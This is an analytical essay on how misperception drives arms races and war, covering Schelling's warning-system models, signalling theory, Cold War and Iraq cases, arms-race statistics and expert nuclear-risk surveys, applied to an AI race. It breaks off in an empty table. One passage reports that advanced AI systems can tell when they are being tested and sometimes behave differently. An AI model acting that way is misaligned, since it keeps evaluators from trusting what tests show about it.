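Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear of a surprise attack could lead two rational governments to start a war. In the version printed in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines an armed householder who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar thinks so.

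In Schelling's first model, a small fear on each side does not grow with every round of this reasoning, though it seems as if it should. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, suffering one is worth −h, and simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has some known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake. A side prefers to hold back as long as its rival's chance of such an attack is below 1 − h. If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, the limit is 50%. When both sides are below the limit, they hold back, and their worries about each other's worries add nothing. When either side is above it, both attack.

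Fear does build up gradually once Schelling adds an imperfect warning system. Such a system can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and for a given amount of money, reducing one error increases the other. A state that becomes more worried will accept weaker evidence of an attack. It is then more likely to "retaliate" against nothing, so its rival has more reason to worry and lowers its own standard of evidence. (There is a partial brake. A more alert rival is harder to surprise, which makes a mistaken attack on it more costly.)

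Both sides would be safer if both demanded stronger evidence. If they were equally likely to attack deliberately and had to have identical warning systems, they would do best with none, much like the peaceful states in the worked example. This holds only while a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace. If it is worth more, each side needs some warning to deter the other from attacking.

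Schelling also saw that such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because the danger depends on how long a commander will wait to be sure an attack is real, which outsiders cannot observe. An AI warning system has a similar setting, the confidence level at which it reports an attack. A rival can photograph a radar station but cannot see this threshold, and the owner can change it in a moment. Schelling suggested that the richer side might benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system.

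### When talk helps and when bluffing makes it worthless

An obvious remedy is for the two governments to tell each other they mean no harm. Baliga and Sjöström study whether such talk can work when nobody can enforce a promise.

In their model, each state privately knows what a new weapon would cost it in money, politics or conscience. To add illustrative numbers, suppose these costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A state loses 120 if it holds back while its rival builds, and gains 5 if it builds while its rival holds back. Only the 5% of states with costs below 5 would build against a rival certain to hold back. But a state that faces a 5% chance of meeting one of them will build if its own cost is below 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 120, or 10.75. Almost 11% of states will now build, and that higher risk leads more states to do the same. The share rises to 17%, 25% and 34%, and after nine rounds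 of this reasoning every state builds, although at least 95% of them would have preferred that nobody did.

The chain breaks if states with low costs are rare enough, because a reluctant state is then unlikely to meet one. It can also break if everyone knows either state's true costs, so clear motives on one side may be enough.

When neither condition holds, talk can still help. Baliga and Sjöström divide states into very tough, fairly tough and normal types, with normal states the most reluctant to build weapons. Before deciding, each state announces that it is a "dove" or a "hawk". Normal states call themselves doves, and so do very tough states, which lie to keep their rivals unarmed. Fairly tough states call themselves hawks because they care most about matching their rival's choice. If both sides say "hawk", neither builds. If the messages differ, both build. If both say "dove", normal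 states hold back and very tough ones build.

Talk works here because fear of the toughest states spread to normal states through the fairly tough ones. Once the fairly tough states have identified themselves, a normal state that hears "dove" knows that its rival is either normal or very tough. If very tough states are rare, the normal state can accept the risk, and the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

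States cannot be relied on to say truthfully whether they are peaceful "doves" or tough "hawks". Every state wants its rival unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so hawks would also claim to be doves. Baliga and Sjöström show that every state then arms. There is also always a possible outcome in which states ignore each other's messages. Talk cannot help in a prisoner's dilemma, and a large advantage from striking first can turn the stag hunt into one. Talk also cannot solve Schelling's problem of faulty warning systems.

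Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of both outcomes. Hitler signed a naval agreement in 1935 that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one, but he did not intend to keep to it. The US and Soviet leaders who agreed to a partial nuclear test ban in 1963 may both have been sincere. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases fit the model's categories but do not test it, because Baliga and Sjöström already knew how each one ended.

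In a crisis, a weak state can also bluff by pretending to be strong, the opposite of a dangerous state pretending to be harmless in an arms race. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is costly to both sides, there is normally some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and Fearon asked why they do not agree on it.

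Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, state A would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A expects to gain 50 from a war, and B expects to lose 70, so any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. Now suppose A has secretly found a way to disable B's air defences, which raises its chance of winning to 90%. A will accept no less than 80, while B still offers no more than 70. A could tell B about its advantage, but it would make the same claim without one to get a better deal. If A proved it, B would repair the flaw and A would lose the advantage.

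In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) state that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when states have private information about the balance of power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes an AI version of this problem, in which one side enters a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already compromised its systems through secret cyberattacks. Both sides may then think they have a good chance of winning.

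Besides private information, Fearon also explains war by the inability of a state growing stronger to commit itself to not using that strength later. Jervis similarly notes that future leaders may not share the intentions of present ones. A declining state may therefore prefer to fight early even if it knows exactly how strong its rival is. Better information would not solve this problem and could make it more urgent.

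### Why AI makes signals harder to send and to read

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when rivals compete for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Several of the problems it describes also apply to weaker systems. A state can copy software, hide it, or reveal only the parts it wants a rival to see, whereas satellites can photograph missiles and inspectors can count them.

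Civilian and military AI also look alike. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubts that outside signs alone can show whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work, although he has some hope for checks built into hardware and software. Jervis warned about this situation, in which a state cannot show that its preparations are harmless. In the worked example, this would raise the false-alarm rate, because a large cluster of chips bought for medical research might look like part of a weapons programme.

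Hidden programmes also weaken restraint in the example, but less than false alarms do. If intelligence services caught only 50% of hostile states instead of 90%, a state that received an all-clear would still put the chance of its rival showing restraint at 69%, just enough for it to hold back. Raising the false-alarm rate from 20% to 35% eliminates restraint.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate, so two governments could reach different conclusions about the balance of power. Advanced systems can also often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A state whose targeting system would not fire without an order therefore could not prove this convincingly with a demonstration.

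If an autonomous vehicle fires a missile by mistake, the launch may look deliberate to a rival state, which has to guess whether anyone ordered it. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* adds that a third party could disguise a cyberattack on a nuclear command system as the work of a rival state.

Fearon, in a 2025 essay in the same collection as Brundage's, sees one possible benefit in this confusion. A commander who cannot tell whether an enemy has got into his systems has less confidence in any complicated operation, including an attack. Fearon thinks that if both sides were equally unsure, the effect might slightly favour peace. That seems plausible for a planned invasion, but it is less reassuring when a state thinks it is already under attack and has minutes to respond.

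AI could shorten those minutes further. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) mainly warns about systems that work as designed but still misread the other side. Its case study is Russia, whose official idea of "strategic deterrence" covers military and non-military pressure in both peace and war. Western governments tend to rely more on norms and economic sanctions. Software built around one side's assumptions might classify the other side's warning as preparation for an attack. The paper presents this as a possible danger and does not claim that Russia already uses AI in this way.

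Some scholars she discusses expect AI to reduce misunderstanding by detecting threats more accurately or helping leaders rehearse a crisis. She replies that these benefits depend on transparent systems, shared procedures and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. AI also has little evidence to learn from because governments keep many nuclear near-misses secret, and a system trained on the known cases would not show what was missing.

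### Would faster development end the ambiguity?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but not how close their rivals are. The longer this lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. She argues that quick, visible progress would give them a common understanding of what AI can do. AGI could then help by modelling how a rival might interpret a blockade or a troop movement, ideally through simulations whose assumptions both sides could compare.

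She also assumes that governments and leading companies can see enough, such as test results and the amount of computing power in use, to follow one another's progress. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might judge secrecy worthwhile. Fast development without openness would leave less time to correct a mistaken belief, while a slow pace might also be safe if states were open. Her argument therefore seems to depend mostly on openness, which can raise or lower the danger in the race models.

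Her historical example also weakens the argument, because it shows that ambiguity continued after the technology arrived. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to deep uncertainty, but the United States had already built and used the atomic bomb by then, and most of those crises took place after both sides had it.

Brundage objects to speed itself, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. The two also disagreed about timing. In 2025 Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do, so they would gain little by shortening it further.

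Visible progress could also frighten a rival into acting. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says the United States and China probably would not lightly attack a nuclear-armed state over its AI research, partly because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It says an attack would be more likely if one side could plainly see that the other's AI was improving itself very rapidly. This is Fearon's problem of a growing power that cannot make a binding promise. Kreps's remedy would reduce mistakes about who is ahead, but the state that is behind might also learn from it that it has little time left.

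### Could AI expose submarines and mobile missiles?

A state can tolerate a lot of uncertainty if its second-strike capability is secure. Jervis observes that states able to survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before they respond. Some analysts fear that AI could combine data from many sensors, locate missile submarines and mobile launchers, and let an attacker destroy them all at once.

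Fearon's 2025 essay argues that this is unlikely against a state that has taken care to protect its forces. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same time, and could never test the whole operation beforehand. If an attack on 200 targets had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would destroy all of them only 13% of the time. A flaw in something that all the weapons share, such as their communications, would be a greater danger. Fearon proposes isolating those systems more strictly from outside networks, and adds that disabling communications would in any case give the attacker only temporary relief.

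The defender can also respond by using decoys, moving its forces at random or finding new places to hide them. Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. Russia set a precedent when it responded to US missile defences by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids them altogether.

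This is a strong argument against a deliberate first strike, because a sensible attacker would need great confidence and could not get it. It is weaker on how a frightened defender might behave. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike while the defender was still adapting, and that the countermeasures could bring dangers of their own. One countermeasure he mentions is programming missiles in advance to need no contact after launch, which protects them from interference but prevents anyone from correcting a mistake. He thinks war is more likely to come from mutual fear in a crisis than from a planned attack.

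Karl Mueller, a defence analyst writing in the same collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter for stability even when the beliefs are wrong. Schelling's first model shows how much they could matter. When a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, and suffering one is correspondingly harmful, each side can tolerate up to a 50% chance that the other will attack without good reason. If leaders believe that AI has raised the value of a successful surprise attack from half to nine tenths that of peace, they can tolerate only a 10% chance, even if the weapons have not changed.

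A nuclear power therefore has a reason to want its rival to feel that the rival's own submarines and missiles are secure. Around 1960 some American defence analysts argued that both superpowers would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better against attack. But Jervis notes that a rival with safer weapons is harder to coerce and may use that safety to act more aggressively elsewhere.

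## The historical record: past arms races, hidden programmes and false alarms

Governments have built weapons, put forces on alert and gone to war over weapons or plans that their rivals did not have. Historians can trace how the mistakes arose because some archives have opened and some of the people involved have talked. Showing that a mistake caused a build-up is usually harder, because a government that wants a weapon anyway has a motive to believe that its rival has one.

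### The Soviet biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. As Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Americans destroyed their stocks in 1971 and 1972, and Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two superpowers removed the British draft's provisions for verification. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

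While negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government was planning the largest biological weapons programme in history. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, dates the decision to start it to some time between 1969 and 1971. The country had worked on biological weapons since 1928, and the new programme would use genetic engineering to improve on natural pathogens. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, ran much of the work. The programme violated the convention from the day the treaty came into force until at least 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

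Soviet officials justified the work by saying that the United States had only pretended to stop. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had been told this at briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The claim was false, but it was believable for several reasons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could also say that the work had moved to universities and private companies, which a tour of the empty laboratories could not disprove.

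Soviet officers also seem to have assumed that American publications, like Soviet ones, reflected official views. In 1970 a US Army journal ran an article speculating about weapons that would harm some ethnic groups more than others. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Zilinskas thinks officers drew the same conclusion about the American one. Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, habitually exaggerated American strength because frightening figures brought in money for weapons. In Zilinskas's view, its most senior directors must have known that the American programme was over, but they did not necessarily tell the people below them.

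The United States had itself encouraged Soviet belief in a hidden American biological weapons programme. In the late 1960s its agencies ran a secret deception campaign which falsely implied that one existed. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) identifies one of the channels as Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer spying for the Americans. The campaign continued after Nixon announced the end of the US programme, so Moscow was receiving contradictory messages from different parts of the US government. In mid-1971 the FBI described the operation to a group of State Department officials. One of them alerted the National Security Council, and the campaign apparently stopped.

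Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, call this "a horrendous mistake by the United States". They write that the false belief may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The evidence that the deception had this effect is thin. Garthoff's case relies on timing, since the Soviet leadership stepped up the programme in January 1973, after the false reports had arrived. But the basic decision came earlier, no available Politburo document mentions the reports, and none of the former participants had heard of them. The book concludes that the campaign may have reinforced something Soviet officials already believed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

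Zilinskas later listed six reasons for the Soviet decision, none of which was American disinformation. Officials in the old programme wanted to keep it going, and the civilian biotechnology industry offered good cover. The armed forces copied new Western technology almost automatically. They also thought they were behind the United States and feared a war with China, which had a much larger population. They expected to keep the programme secret. Ambitious scientists wanted money for genetics, a field in which the Soviet Union had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed a crank theory of heredity. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, but that one new weapon would get full support.

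The false belief probably mattered most as an answer to internal critics. Some Soviet officers thought biological weapons were useless to a country with so many nuclear ones. That argument became hard to maintain once intelligence reports claimed that the Americans were using genetic engineering to make new weapons, because the officers couldn't check the reports. So the belief may have made the programme bigger and easier to approve without being the reason for it. The belief also persisted. In May 1990, after a defector had exposed the programme to Britain, the Politburo member in charge of military industry told Mikhail Gorbachev in a memorandum about the programme that the United States was doing the same thing. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has published the memorandum in translation.

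American intelligence made the opposite mistake. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe its information on the Soviet programme in the 1970s as meagre and often of doubtful value. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and outsiders argued over the cause until the 1990s. Because the treaty did not provide for inspections, other states could not use it to expose Soviet cheating, and the United States could not use it to prove that it had ended its own programme.

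Soviet deception about chemical weapons also misled the United States. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet Union tried to look stronger than it was, and senior American officials came to believe that it would use chemical weapons in a war even if NATO did not. A Soviet general who had helped plan strategy later said that chemical weapons were secondary and meant only for retaliation.

### The missile gap

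In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. A US intelligence estimate in 1958 said that the Soviet Union could have 500 of them by 1961 or 1962. By early 1960 the forecast for mid-1961 had fallen to between 140 and 200. In September 1961 analysts using photographs from the first spy satellites estimated that between 10 and 25 were already in place, but the real number was about four.

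Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about missile production were part of the reason the United States overestimated the Soviet arsenal. American spy planes had photographed only some of the places where missiles might be, so analysts estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed they were building that many. In fact, Khrushchev had decided to wait for a better missile because the first Soviet intercontinental missile was huge, expensive and slow to fuel. The estimates also tended to follow the interests of whoever made them. In 1960 the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, forecast 200 Soviet missiles for the following year, while the Army and Navy forecast 50.

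John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded within weeks of taking office that there was no gap, or that it favoured the United States. The build-up went ahead anyway, and by 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. McNamara said that year that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. That lack of knowledge can only be part of the explanation, since the government settled on most of those numbers after it knew that the gap was imaginary. A mistaken belief helped to start the build-up, but domestic politics kept it going. The general in charge of American bombers and missiles had asked for 10,000 Minutemen, and Congress was unwilling to buy only a few.

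Correcting the mistake also had harmful effects. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official announced that the United States was well ahead, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. A year later Khrushchev put medium-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the long-range ones he lacked. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up in intercontinental missiles. Americans' mistaken fear in 1960 that they were behind had helped to cause this buildup.

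### The autumn of 1983

In May 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that the United States might be preparing a surprise nuclear attack and ordered them to look for signs of it. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". American leaders had no such plan, but Soviet leaders remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, and NATO was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

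RYAN was badly designed for finding out whether the West was about to attack. Moscow sent its officers abroad lists of warning signs to watch for, such as how many lights were on at night in the British defence ministry and whether blood banks were paying more for blood, but it did not ask for evidence that no attack was coming. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them, and the reports then alarmed Moscow.

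The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength. A board of advisers to the US president described the model in a secret 1990 review of the period, which the government released in 2015. The model used about 40,000 pieces of military, economic and political data to score the Soviet Union against a fixed US score of 100. A score of 60 counted as safe and 40 as dangerous, and in 1984 the score was 45. The result depended on what the people who chose the data and weights already feared.

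On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He did not trust the new system, ground radar showed nothing, and he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

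People probably overstate Petrov's role when they describe him as the man who prevented a nuclear war. His job was to report the warning, and he had no authority to launch anything. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would not have fired on a satellite signal alone. On that view, Petrov was one of several safeguards, and nobody knows how well the others would have worked because they were not needed.

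From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union responded by putting some of its nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed this and advised against raising the American alert level. He did not know how frightened Soviet leaders might be, and wrote in 1989 that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known.

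Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that they had not believed war was near. The 1990 review rejected this and concluded that the United States might have put relations on a hair trigger without knowing it. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles used archives from former Soviet allies to argue that their intelligence services had followed Able Archer closely and understood that it was an exercise. He adds that RYAN was still being set up in 1983. The historian Vojtech Mastny had also doubted that war was close.

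The alert does not show that Soviet leaders expected an attack, because a government that was fairly sure it was watching an exercise would also ready its aircraft as a precaution. The most important Soviet records remain closed. RYAN probably made Soviet leaders' fears worse, but it is much less certain that they nearly acted on them. Their fear did have one good effect, because Gordievsky's reports of it reached Ronald Reagan, who took a more conciliatory tone from early 1984. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to learn that Soviet leaders were truly afraid of an American attack.

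### Iraq before 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had probably stockpiled between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country under Charles Duelfer, reported in 2004 that Iraq had held no significant stocks since 1991, the year it ended its nuclear weapons programme.

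Iraq had created much of the suspicion itself. After losing the Gulf War in 1991, it had to declare its weapons to United Nations inspectors. It hid many of them, then secretly destroyed most of those and kept few records. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in 1995, Iraq had to admit that it had been lying. It later said that nothing was left but could not prove it, and inspectors had good reason not to take its word. Western agencies also made mistakes. They relied on an Iraqi defector who had made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and they took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things.

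The Duelfer report says that Saddam wanted to leave some doubt about his weapons, mainly to deter Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years in the 1980s. If so, he needed to convince the inspectors that he was unarmed while letting Iran suspect that he was not. Even his own generals were unsure, and some were shocked when he told them shortly before the invasion that Iraq had no such weapons.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, gives more weight to confusion within the regime. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) she uses Iraqi records and interviews to argue that a state that has cheated may be punished for old violations if it confesses, but that nobody will believe it has stopped unless it does. Iraqi leaders became more willing to cooperate over time, but officials who had spent years hiding things did not always obey new orders to reveal them, or did not believe the orders were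 sincere. Inspectors saw the resulting confusion as a deliberate policy of concealment.

The two accounts have different implications for AI-enabled weapons. If Saddam was bluffing, better communication with Washington would have helped only if Iran could not overhear it. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, even a government that wants to be open may fail to be, because it does not fully control or understand what its own agencies are doing. Neither account fully explains the war, since some American officials wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons. Iraq also differs from the Cold War cases because the stronger side attacked to disarm the weaker one and did not expect nuclear retaliation.

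### Do arms races lead to war?

Four cases are too few to show how often arms races end badly. Political scientists have tried to find out by counting disputes between states and checking whether those that followed an arms race were more likely to become wars.

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Wallace estimated how fast each side's military spending was growing just before the dispute, multiplied the two rates, and counted a high enough product as an arms race.

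Several critics, including Paul Diehl, who tried to repeat the study in 1983, objected to how Wallace had coded his cases. Wallace never published his index in full, and Diehl could not reproduce it. Multiplying growth rates can also make a one-sided build-up look like a race. If both countries increase spending by 10% a year, the product is 100, but it is also 100 if one increases spending by 25% and the other by an ordinary 4%. The most damaging objection was that much of Wallace's evidence came from the two world wars, split into pairs of opponents. He counted each pair separately, so a war between three allies and two enemies would count as six wars. Some pairs, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, began fighting when a world war was already under way.

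Using different rules from Wallace, Diehl found that 3 of 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with 10 of 74 others. That difference could be chance, but 12 disputes are too few to show that arms races are harmless. If each dispute is treated as an independent trial, 3 wars in 12 is consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 57%. Diehl's numbers are good evidence against Wallace's 82% but weak evidence against a moderate effect.

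Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested the contested link between arms races and war by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. The link was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and it held when she removed the disputed pairs of states from the world wars. In one test using Diehl's measure, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 17 of the 204 other disputes. A difference that large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000.

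| Count | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one | Share of all wars that followed an arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 disputes (4%) | 88% |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 disputes (25%) | 10 of 74 disputes (14%) | 23% |
| Sample | 14 of 53 disputes (26%) | 17 of 204 disputes (8%) | 45% |

Apart from Wallace's, these counts suggest that about a quarter of disputes after an arms race become wars. That is two or three times the usual rate, so an arms race looks like a warning sign. The same counts also show that most wars happen without one.

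Another weakness of all three counts is that they start from disputes, so they leave out every case in which an arms race deterred one. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) set out to fix this. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose 100 pairs of rivals do not race, and 50 of them get into a dispute, of which 5 go to war. Another 100 pairs race, and because both sides are heavily armed, only 10 get into a dispute, of which 3 go to war. A count that starts from disputes would suggest that racing triples the chance that a dispute leads to war, from 10% to 30%, even though racing reduced the number of wars from 5 to 3.

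Gibler and his co-authors therefore identified arms races first, among pairs of long-standing rivals between 1816 and 1993, and then checked what followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, with no sign of deterrence. In a later count of 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, which used their method of identifying build-ups, war occurred in 20 of the 95 cases that followed a mutual build-up (21%) and in 180 of the other 2,229 (8%). That count is provisional, and like Wallace's it treats each pair of countries separately. It also includes only confrontations, so it cannot test for deterrence.

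### Racing or rivalry?

Arms races and wars could occur together even if racing did not make war more likely, because states that hate each other are more likely both to race and to fight. Suppose there are 50 disputes between bitter enemies and 200 between milder rivals. Bitter enemies go to war in 30% of their disputes and milder rivals in 5%, whether or not they have been racing. An arms race precedes 40 of the 50 disputes between bitter enemies but only 20 of the 200 between milder rivals.

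The 60 disputes that follow a race then produce 13 wars (12 between bitter enemies and 1 between milder rivals), or 22%. The other 190 produce 12 wars, or 6%. These rates are close to Sample's result, even though racing causes none of the wars in this example.

Gibler and his co-authors compared only rivals, which excludes states that have no quarrel. This reduces the problem but cannot remove it, since some rivals are much more hostile than others and hostility changes over time. They also used a statistical model meant to separate the causes of disputes from the causes of war, and the link remained. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) had asked for tests of this kind to establish whether arms races lead to war directly, lead to it indirectly, or merely appear alongside it.

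States also arm because they expect a war. Ethiopia and Eritrea arguably began building up their forces in about 1996 and went to war in 1998. The build-up may have been a cause of the war if each government armed because the other was arming, but it was an early symptom if each armed because it already expected a war. Records of military spending and wars would look the same in both cases.

Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that even if arms races do cause war, that would not by itself make arming a mistake. A state with an aggressive neighbour may have to arm, and if war follows, it might otherwise have lost without a fight. He criticises only build-ups that do not suit a state's circumstances and leave it less safe than restraint would have. The missile gap build-up looks like one of these, because the threat did not exist. The statistics cannot separate justified build-ups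 from bad ones because they record only whether states armed and whether they fought.

### What the record leaves out

The famous cases show that dangerous misperceptions are possible and how they develop, but not how common they are. People remember the autumn of 1983 because it was frightening, while little is written about the many false alarms that officers dismissed, or about governments that suspected a hidden programme, checked and found nothing. This can exaggerate the danger, but the record can also understate it, because governments hide their worst incidents. The Soviet public learned of Petrov's 1983 false alarm only in the 1990s.

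It is hard to tell how close a near-miss came to war, because no war followed. Both superpowers have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in those 77 years. If the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been about 46%; at 0.1% a year, it would have been about 93%. The absence of nuclear war is reasonably consistent with either rate, although one is ten times the other.

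Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, note that none of the Cold War's smaller conflicts turned into a direct war between the superpowers. They attribute this to careful management, which sometimes barely succeeded and which depended on direct communication, hours in which to decide, and a shared understanding of what might lead to nuclear war. If AI shortens decisions from hours to minutes, this record would be a poor guide to the future. But the claim that management barely succeeded relies on near-misses such as Able Archer, and if historians like Miles are right, the superpowers were further from war than the paper suggests.

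The statistics also address only half of the argument about AI. They record whether arms races end in war, but the race models are about whether racing makes weapons less safe, and there is no comparable count of accidents. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) gives one well-documented example of a military skimping on testing, the American V-22 Osprey aircraft. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, and in April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. No foreign rival was about to field a better aircraft of this kind, so militaries can skimp on testing without a race, and slowing a race would not necessarily stop them.

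None of this history involves modern AI, and competition in AI may not even count as an arms race under the statistical definition. Wallace treated 4% to 5% annual growth in military spending as normal and looked for growth above 10%. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* points out that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget, which was far too little to push growth in total spending above 10%. Military AI has grown since then, but spending growth would still be a poor measure, because two states could completely change their warning and targeting systems through software while their budgets hardly moved.

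The Soviet biological programme is probably the closest precedent for AI-enabled weapons. Satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap, but biological weapons work, like AI work, is hard to distinguish from civilian research and leaves little to photograph. Under those conditions, the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about 20 years, while Soviet officials wrongly believed that the United States had a secret programme too.

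## Studies of people: forecasts, surveys and wargames

Historical evidence cannot establish how likely a nuclear war is, and modern AI has not played a large part in any crisis between nuclear powers. Researchers have therefore asked experts to estimate the danger, presented members of parliament with a hypothetical threat, and had officials act out crises in tabletop exercises. The results are evidence of how people reason about these weapons, but the participants faced no real consequences for their answers or decisions.

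### How likely do experts think a nuclear catastrophe is?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey of nuclear specialists in 2024. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% in a separate sample of 401 members of the public.

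Experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1% to 18.5%. The two medians are equivalent to about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. The long absence of nuclear war is consistent with both, so it doesn't show which is more accurate.

The two groups also differed on how much of the danger comes from misperception. The median expert gave a 1.3% chance that a government would set off a nuclear weapon before 2030 because it wrongly thought it was under attack, and a 1% chance of a deliberate attack based on accurate information. The median superforecaster gave 0.1% for the mistaken attack and 0.5% for the deliberate one. If the superforecasters are right, measures that only prevent misunderstandings address a fairly small part of the risk.

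The median participant would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect, which fits poorly with theories in which peace depends on secure second-strike forces. Many participants would change theirs, but they disagreed about whether the risk would rise or fall.

Williams and colleagues then asked how much each of six measures would reduce the risk. They told participants to count only the measure's own effects and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between states. The table gives the median answers.

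| Measure | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
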